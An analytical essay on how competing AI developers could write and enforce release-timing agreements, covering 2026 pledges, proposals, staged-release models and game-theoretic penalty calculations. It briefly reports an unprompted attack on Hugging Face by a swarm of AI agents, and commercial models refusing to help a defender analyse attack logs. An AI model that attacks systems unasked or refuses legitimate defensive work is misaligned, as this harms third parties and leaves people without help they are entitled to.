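# Enforcing release-timing agreements among competing AI developers

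## Release-timing promises among AI developers up to December 2026

A release-timing commitment is an AI developer's promise not to release a model, or not to put it to a stated use, before a certain date or until a certain condition is met. The most important promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that the industry should slow down, but by 4 December 2026 no binding agreement between rivals on when to release models had become public. The companies had promised to test models, paused some of their own work and proposed laws, but none of these steps was an agreement to delay releases.

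A promise to test a model before release is the promise most easily confused with a promise to wait. A developer that has promised only to test can get a bad result and release the model the next day without breaking that promise. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs already test before release, but he doubts that those tests constrain what the labs release. A promise to test becomes a timing commitment only if the developer also promises to hold the model until it passes.

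A company's own pause concerns timing, but the company owes it to nobody and can end it whenever it likes. On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches blog post about the delay, objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough safety work to resume. The post still accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its 26 October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

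A law binds firms whether or not they agree to it, and the state punishes violations. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would let a regulator forbid the release of a model it found too dangerous. An agreement among rivals is weaker than such a law but stronger than one firm pausing alone. It binds only the firms that sign it (its members) and needs some way to make them comply.

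### Two firms that would both rather wait

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model, and each wants three more months to check it. The table shows what each developer gets from each combination of choices. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A releases** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

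If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 5 by releasing, because releasing gives it the customers to itself for three months. If B releases, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

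Talking beforehand does not help much. A can sincerely promise to wait, but when the day comes it can still get the 5 points by releasing early, and B knows that. Breaking the agreement this way is called defection. A binding agreement changes the payoffs. If A were certain to lose more than 2 points in penalties for releasing early, waiting would be its better choice in both columns.

The real payoffs could favor waiting more than these numbers do. If releasing first were worth only 2, say because a rushed model might cause an accident that turned customers against the whole industry, each firm would prefer to wait as long as it was confident the other would too. The firms would then need reassurance more than punishment. Anthropic's public statements do not settle which version is true. The company conceded in June 2026 that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept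 going, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Amodei later wrote that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Both statements are about waiting while others continue, which is the worst outcome for the waiting firm in either version. It is harder to estimate how much a firm would gain by breaking a pact that its rivals were keeping, because no such pact has existed.

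There are also more than two firms involved, and Anthropic said in June that a pause would be meaningful only if "multiple well-resourced labs" agreed to it, with rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. A promise to slow down if everybody else does commits a firm to little when at least one rival looks certain to refuse, and Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June offer for that reason. That seems too harsh, because somebody has to make the first conditional offer if there is ever to be an agreement, though the offer requires nothing of the firm that makes it until the others accept.

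### Pledges from 2023 to the summer of 2026

The early pledges were mostly about safety practice. Fifteen US companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments included testing before release but set no waiting period. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries each pledged to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. Because this pledge put a condition on release, it was a precursor to release-timing commitments. But each company set its own threshold, and no company's pledge depended on what its competitors did.

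The next official step in the United States was also about testing. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed his own, which set up a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

That same week, the two leading rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, disagreed about who should decide the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, and that it planned to work with others to make a credible pause possible. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules.

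In July employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter could not commit their employers to anything, but the phrase caught on, and Amodei adopted it two months later. In early August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it planned to regulate frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

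### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei (2026) published his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

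His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access close to an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally. That step would make a timing promise easier to check, but it does not include one. A timing agreement between rivals would have to come from the second step. Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination in that step are "legally challenging" and need government support; the obstacle is competition law. He also said that pacing does not mean halting training. He hoped to gain perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability,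 and he claimed that firms could gain this time without giving up commercial advantage if they coordinated. In the table, that is a move from 1 each to 3 each.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Altman then told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. As reported, none of them offered a date or a condition that a rival could have held them to, though their statements were a real change after years of racing each other.

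Others rejected the idea. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, called the warnings irresponsible, and Trump spoke of "hoaxes". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint deserves more attention than the others because a pact among the leaders to hold back products looks like a cartel from the outside, and smaller firms would have to follow rules they did not write.

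### The planned standards body

In July, Hassabis proposed that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American brokers. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body, tentatively named the Standards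 Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had explained what the body could do to a company that ignored its standards.

No launch had been reported by 4 December. A body like this could one day administer a timing rule, since it would already have members, standards and auditors, but its reported tasks do not include release dates. The comparison with FINRA also overstates its power. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. No similar law backs a body that three AI companies set up for themselves.

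### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, with the standards body still not launched, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. According to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he considered two designs for pacing the frontier: capping the computing power that companies spend on raising capabilities, or barring them from training and deploying models above a given capability level until they have matching safeguards. He prefers the safeguards rule, which would in effect impose a release-timing commitment by statute. He also wants compulsory waiting periods of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help improve its successors, and Anthropic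 is testing a 14-day version on itself.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The ceiling would have tiers, and a company would have to show reliable safeguards for each tier before moving up to it. To measure a model's intelligence, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate the score differently, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies. This is a serious defect in a common limit, because two rivals could each claim to be under it and nobody could tell who was right.

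UA.News notes that OpenAI did not say what role government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Neither company's statement was an offer the other could simply sign, and their positions that day were nearly the reverse of those they held in June. Anthropic was asking for a statute, while OpenAI, which had insisted in June that governments must decide, left their role open.

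### The White House Accord

Anthropic, OpenAI and their main American rivals are all represented on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk for xAI and Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

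The Accord fills one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, under which each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
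- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this and of seeing that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet and set standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. The text also contains no penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement before the White House released the text.

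The Accord does not govern when companies release models. Its controls apply while a company trains and deploys a model, but no clause requires the company to delay deployment until the auditor has reported or until it has fixed any faults the auditor found. A board committee might well insist on a delay, but that delay would apply only to its own company. Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord as "a significant positive step" because of its controls and audits, but a chief executive can sincerely support those measures without agreeing to delay any model.

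On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set deadlines. CNA (2026) gives the White House's account, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines do give outsiders something to check in the new year, but they cover hiring people and writing procedures, and a signatory could meet all of them and still release a new model whenever it chose.

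Other joint pledges have the same gap. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the Paris call for AI safety and security, which ten developers have backed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta have not signed. The backers promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, commitments that deal with models already running. King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI to executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, and their backers did not design them to shape future regulation.

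## How waiting periods and staged releases are specified

Suppose two rival developers sign an agreement that neither will release a significantly more capable model until 60 days after training, except for safety purposes. Either company could get around nearly every phrase of this seemingly firm promise without lying.

A timing clause has to specify which models it covers, which event starts the waiting period (the trigger), what the company may and may not do during the wait, what ends the wait, and who can extend it. The invented sentence handles all of these badly.

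If an agreement requires a waiting period only for models that are "significantly more capable" than the previous one, a company could avoid the wait by releasing several modest upgrades that add up to a large gain. The drafters could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full waiting period, using tests named in the agreement.

"After training" is just as vague, because training has no single endpoint. A developer pre-trains a model, fine-tunes it for weeks or months, and may keep adjusting it after release. If the 60 days run from the end of pre-training, the company can spend the whole period fine-tuning, and testers will examine a different model from the one it sells. If they run from the end of all training, the company can start using an unfinished copy before the wait begins. A better trigger is an event that an outsider can date, such as the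 handover of a finished copy to an evaluator, with a new wait if the company substantially retrains the model afterwards.

"Release" is also open to interpretation. A company that gives a "preview" to 200 corporate customers might claim that it has released nothing. If the term covers only access by outsiders, the company's own engineers can use the model from the first day. A company can also interpret the exception for safety work too broadly, a problem discussed in the later section on exemptions.

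The 60-day waiting period ends whatever the testers have found, and nobody has the power to extend it. If a tester discovers on day 59 that the model can break into banks, the company can release it on day 61 and still comply with the agreement. The parties could replace the date with a condition, such as "until the model is safe", but then somebody has to decide whether it is. If the company decides this itself, it has promised little more than to follow its own judgment.

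### Limits on release, internal use and training

A limit on public release keeps a model away from customers, including any who would misuse it, but the developer can still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. A limit on internal use slows that research but may still let the company sell the model immediately. A limit on training delays the new model, though researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have.

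Anthropic imposed both waiting periods and staged releases on itself in the autumn of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It will extend the pre-training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Tech Trenches describes the release hold more narrowly, as applying to some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that spot and block harmful requests.

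Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A rival that agreed to "do what Anthropic is doing" would not know which models to hold back, or for how long.

### Thirty days of review before release

In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026) and suggested that developers at first voluntarily share their models with it for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests were shown to work, the government could make them compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

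The proposal is strongest on which models it covers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold, and keep both up to date. Any model above the threshold would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether anyone could download it. Models below the threshold, perhaps from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. This standard is much firmer than "significantly more capable", although a developer that knows the benchmarks has a reason to keep its score just below the threshold. Hassabis accepts that the labs would help design the early tests, and he wants the body to develop enough expertise to write its own secret tests.

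The words "up to" in "up to 30 days" cause more confusion. Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) treated the 30 days as the length of the review, while ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* treated them as the deadline for labs to hand over their models. Read literally, 30 days is only a maximum, so a lab that submitted a model two days before release would comply. Changing the wording to "at least 30 days" would remove the ambiguity and turn the testing arrangement into a waiting period.

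Nothing in the voluntary stage depends on the evaluation's result. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that the body would evaluate whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are." That criticism is fair for the voluntary stage but weaker for the compulsory stage, when failing would keep a model off the American market. The developer could still use the failed model inside the company. The only part of the plan that would apply to internal use is a reserve power to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) leads with that power, but Hassabis gives it half a sentence and does not say what would trigger it.

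TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of three rivals, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, endorsed the plan within a day or so. Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. The plan may have been well received partly because it would have placed little extra burden on the American labs. ITPro notes that the US government was already pressing developers to submit models a month before release, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed wide releases under pressure from the administration. A known 30-day review is easier to plan around than unpredictable government requests.

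### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

Amodei's proposed statutory waiting period of 60 to 90 days applies to internal use. It would cover any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The 30-day review names no party with that power. The proposal uses the same vague phrase about capabilities as the invented sentence above, and a statute would need to define it.

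According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period begins after the company trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but work on alignment, security and safety may go ahead. The wait ends after 14 days, regardless of what the company has learned. Anthropic may lengthen it in future but has not promised to.

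This kind of limit can also help a competitor. If Anthropic began selling a new model to the public during the 14 days, a rival could in principle use it for its own research while Anthropic's researchers waited. A statute, or an agreement that bound every member, could bar all of them from using the model for research during that period.

The argument for starting with internal use is that AI already seems to help a great deal there. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

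The only detailed estimates of how much time this would gain come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the group's model estimates for two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

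| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. If companies could avoid it by calling each upgrade insignificant, the wait would have less effect. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid, AI-driven progress.

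In these results, a wait that applies to each new model sets a developer back by roughly the length of a single wait in total by the time AI research is fully automated, even after many generations of models. This is presumably because the developer's researchers keep working with older models while they wait for each new one.

The group's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that the rest of the company's research continues as before. By this estimate, the delay slows capabilities much less than 14 days of restricted use would, if the 14-day rule lasts. The comparison covers only the pace of capabilities and leaves out the value of better protection against theft of the model, which was one of the reasons Anthropic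 gave for the delay.

### Capping computing power or requiring safeguards

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. A rule about public release does little to control that. The group prefers to cap the computing power, or compute, that a company may use for AI research and development. Amodei prefers to bar companies from training or deploying models above a capability level until they have safeguards to match.

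The disagreement is about whether anyone can tell when safeguards are good enough. Lifland wants the government to have the power to block a model, but he thinks these decisions will involve contested judgment calls because the science of assessing the risks is immature. He also doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI. If he is right, a rule that lets a company proceed once it has shown adequate safeguards depends on a finding that nobody can yet make reliably, and a company in a hurry will produce the finding it needs. thezvi has a similar worry about compulsory risk reports, because he cannot see how to specify one that an unwilling company would find hard to game. A regulator can measure compute without having to judge a model's risks or safeguards.

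*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also offers some theoretical support for the claim that a cap would slow progress. It presents a simple model of the time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete. In this model, compute contributes both through training and through the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. Because compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, it would then double every eight.

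The derivation depends on a contestable assumption about where better algorithms come from, which rules out runaway software improvement without extra chips. This is a problem because the waiting periods are meant to prevent such runaway improvement. A cap on research compute might still restrain it by limiting the number of experiments, but this model cannot show that it would.

Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, and he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. On that view, a rule that ends when the safety work is done makes sense because it rewards a company for doing the work quickly, whereas a cap on compute holds back careful and careless companies alike. But a cap has an important advantage between rivals who distrust each other, because a dispute over how much compute a company used is much easier to settle than one over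 whether its safeguards are adequate.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

A safeguards rule can also be an agreement among developers. The most detailed design for one, *Coordinated pausing* (2023), predates the 2026 proposals. Alaga and Schuett wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Under their scheme, when one company makes a dangerous discovery, it and the others stop work.

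Suppose developer A finds in testing that its new model can help somebody design a biological weapon. Under the scheme:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities of this sort.
2. When A's model fails, A stops training and fine-tuning it, does not deploy it, and restricts access to similar models already on the market. It also stops developing similar models and publishing related research.
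3. A or a third party notifies the other developers, and they pause their work on similar models as well.
4. A contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally under the eye of a third party.
5. The developers resume once they reach a safety threshold.

Unlike a fixed waiting period, the scheme requires no delay until a model fails a test, so firms might sign it more readily. But nearly everything then depends on the test, and Alaga and Schuett don't specify the failing score. They want it high because a pause is so disruptive, but low enough to catch every dangerous model. They also don't define "similar" models, though they suggest architecture, size, training data or compute as possible measures. Developer B could read A's notice, decide that its own architecture is different enough, and continue without pausing. Any real agreement would have to define similarity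 by the capability that A discovered, and require B to test for it.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the threshold for resuming higher than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests, because a developer can often train away the particular failure an evaluator found without removing the underlying ability. They also ask members not to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of frontier models, because nobody can restrict access to a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

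They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has control.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developers, a third party or both | Nobody; there is only public pressure and whistleblowing | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
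| Mutual auditor | An auditor that all members share | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In the voluntary version, a developer can run its own tests so that its model stays under the danger threshold. Companies whose models did not fail will also want to resume before the one whose model did. The pausing agreement is a contract among rivals, with an arbitrator for disputes, and Alaga and Schuett warn that it may breach competition law. If the members vote on when to resume, a company that is behind has a reason to vote for delay, because it gains from every extra week the leader waits.

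Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. Every developer gives the same auditor permission to test its models, tell the others about a failure and decide when work resumes, so all members face the same tests and thresholds. Alaga and Schuett also considered letting each developer choose its own auditor, but saw that companies lagging behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, which a shared auditor makes harder. A shared auditor also concentrates a lot of power in one organisation, and developers that stand to lose billions of dollars may refuse to give it that power.

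### Staged releases and what counts as release

A company can also slow a release by staging it, giving the model to a limited group first and widening access in steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model. Its largest version became available for download 264 days after the company announced it, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot moved faster with Kimi K3 in July 2026, offering the model over the internet on the day of the announcement and publishing the weights 11 days later. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, so most people who could download it could not run it themselves.

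A release-timing agreement needs to define "release." Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when customers can use it on the developer's servers, when anyone can download the weights, and when a particular group of users can use it in practice. An agreement that names only a "release date" lets a member choose among them. It could also leave announcements unrestricted, which matters because developers compete for attention and investment.

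Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity abilities, and didn't release it more widely until June. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that the model's abilities had been a "warning shot". The White House soon complicated the schedule by imposing a temporary export ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ITPro reports. Since a company's own restraint and a government order can both delay a release, an agreement should specify whether time spent under a government ban counts towards a member's waiting period.

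A developer can also release a model's abilities on a different schedule from the model itself. Suppose it gives a new model to a few organisations first and to all paying customers within days, but lets only selected users do advanced cybersecurity work with it. Under a clause that covered "the model", the developer's wait would end within days, but under one that covered the model's most dangerous abilities, it could last as long as the cybersecurity restriction stayed in place.

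Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos were not a commitment to a competitor. A binding agreement to stage a release would have to specify who may be in the first group, how large that group may grow, and what must happen before the next group gets access. Without a size limit, a company could keep adding customers to its "limited preview" until it had sold the model to every willing buyer.

### When withholding a model delays the defenders

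The usual argument for a staged release of a model with strong cyber abilities is that it lets defenders such as banks, hospitals and software maintainers find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model to exploit them. But skilled attackers may have other ways to get a similar model. They can steal one, train a copy on the original's answers, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. A small hospital probably can't do any of these, so withholding the model may delay the hospital more than the attackers.

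Commey built a mathematical model of this problem. Each group without access obtains an adequate substitute at a random time. Sophisticated adversaries succeed at a constant rate λ_S and ordinary defenders at a constant rate λ_D, so the average time to a substitute is 1/λ for each group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average times of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

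Under restriction, adversaries have more expected discounted time with the capability than defenders if and only if they obtain substitutes at a higher rate (λ_S > λ_D). The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is that group's rate. An immediate public release would increase the group's expected access at that date by the same amount. With the illustrative rates, the increase after one year is about 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders, so release would help defenders more if the model is equally useful to both.

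A developer may still have reason not to release the model. A public release gives it to opportunists, the low-skilled attackers who would otherwise have had no substitute, and the developer cannot take back weights that people have already copied. The model may also be far more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find a substitute four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, so release still helps the attackers slightly more.

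A defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model before everyone else, is meant to capture the benefit without that cost. It works only if those defenders put protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

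With Commey's illustrative μ of 2.5, meaning that defenders need almost five months on average, a 30-day window succeeds about 18% of the time, a 90-day window about 42%, and a one-year window about 70%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ_S = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and even a longer window cannot raise the rate above one in nine.

These rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and changing the assumptions changes the policy results a great deal. Commey compared the defender-first window with permanent controlled access, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions, across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. When Commey narrowed or widened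 the input ranges, the share of combinations in which controlled access came out best varied from 7.7% to 32.3%. The percentages therefore depend on the chosen inputs and are not the odds that a policy is right.

There is some evidence that the gap between restricted and freely available models is short. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed as well on its cyber evaluations as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's earlier figure was six to ten months. The lag does not show how soon a given criminal group could use such a model, but a member that withheld its own model for a year would probably be protecting very little by the end.

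Restrictions on AI models hindered the defender in the Hugging Face attack. The company wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards treated the material as hostile. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. As Commey points out, this does not show that a wider release of other models would have prevented the attack.

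A developer also has a financial reason to prefer a long restricted phase, because controlled access protects its subscription revenue whether or not any defender benefits. Commey therefore recommends tying a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of the open-source software that many organisations depend on. The developer would then have to show what its chosen defenders had fixed, and wider access would depend on that work instead of a date the developer picked.

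## Why a firm would release early and how large a penalty must be

Even under a perfectly worded timing clause, each member is tempted to release while its rivals wait, as in the prisoner's dilemma between A and B. Unlike A and B, who chose only once, real developers release models every few weeks. Rivals can therefore respond soon, and a firm has to weigh the sales from releasing early against that response. Economists analyse such choices as a repeated game, and use the same reasoning to explain how price-fixing cartels can hold together although no court will enforce their agreements.

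### When keeping the agreement pays

Suppose a member earns c a month while everyone waits, mostly by selling its older models. If it secretly sells its new model, it earns a larger sum, d, each month for the L months it takes the other members to find out. They then stop waiting too, a punishment game theorists call reversion, and competition cuts the firm's earnings to p a month, which is less than c.

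The firm also values a dollar next month less than a dollar today. If its monthly discount factor, δ, is 0.95, next month's dollar is worth 95 cents to it now.

Over an unlimited future, waiting is worth c/(1 − δ) to the firm. Defecting is worth [d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L]/(1 − δ), which is L months at d followed by p for good. Waiting is at least as profitable if

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The left side is the value today of a dollar received when the punishment starts, so it shrinks as detection gets slower. The right side is the monthly gain from cheating, divided by the fall in monthly earnings once the others respond.

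Take c = 10, d = 16, p = 6 and δ = 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The right side is 6/10, or 0.6. If the others need two months to detect a breach, the left side is 0.90 and the firm keeps the agreement. If they need ten months, the left side is 0.599 and the firm does very slightly better by cheating.

| Months until detection | δ^L | Value of cheating (waiting is worth 200) | Fine that would deter without reversion |
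|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 140 | 13 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 173 | 43 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 194 | 70 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 200.3 | 80 |

The last column replaces reversion with a single fine. A firm that cheats pays the fine when the others find out, then goes back to waiting with them. The fine must equal the extra 6 a month the firm earned by cheating, plus interest at its discount rate, which comes to (d − c)(1 − δ^L)/[(1 − δ)δ^L]. This is a little more than one month's normal earnings after two months of cheating, and eight months' earnings after ten. Monitoring that detected cheating sooner would let the members agree on a smaller fine.

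Reversion does not need to last forever either. With a two-month lag, four months of open competition are enough to deter the firm, provided that everyone then returns to waiting. With a six-month lag, it takes 16 months. The threat is believable because a firm does best to race when all its rivals are racing. However, the punishment also hurts the members that kept their word.

### What changes the calculation

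The result depends heavily on how patient the firm is. A monthly discount factor of 0.95 makes a dollar a year from now worth 54 cents, which would be extreme for an ordinary company. It may suit an AI developer that doubts whether the agreement or the market will look the same in a year. The agreement holds with a detection lag of up to 50 months at δ = 0.99, but only up to four months at δ = 0.90. A firm about to raise money might act like a firm with the lower δ for a few months, because investors will judge it by the products it is selling that quarter.

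Firms outside the agreement can weaken it by continuing to release models and taking customers from the members, which makes waiting less profitable. If c falls from 10 to 8 while d and p stay the same, the right side rises to 0.8 and the longest tolerable lag falls from nine months to four.

Chinese developers are the obvious outsiders to an American agreement. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. A short pact among American firms could still hold, but its members would have more reason to leave as Chinese developers caught up.

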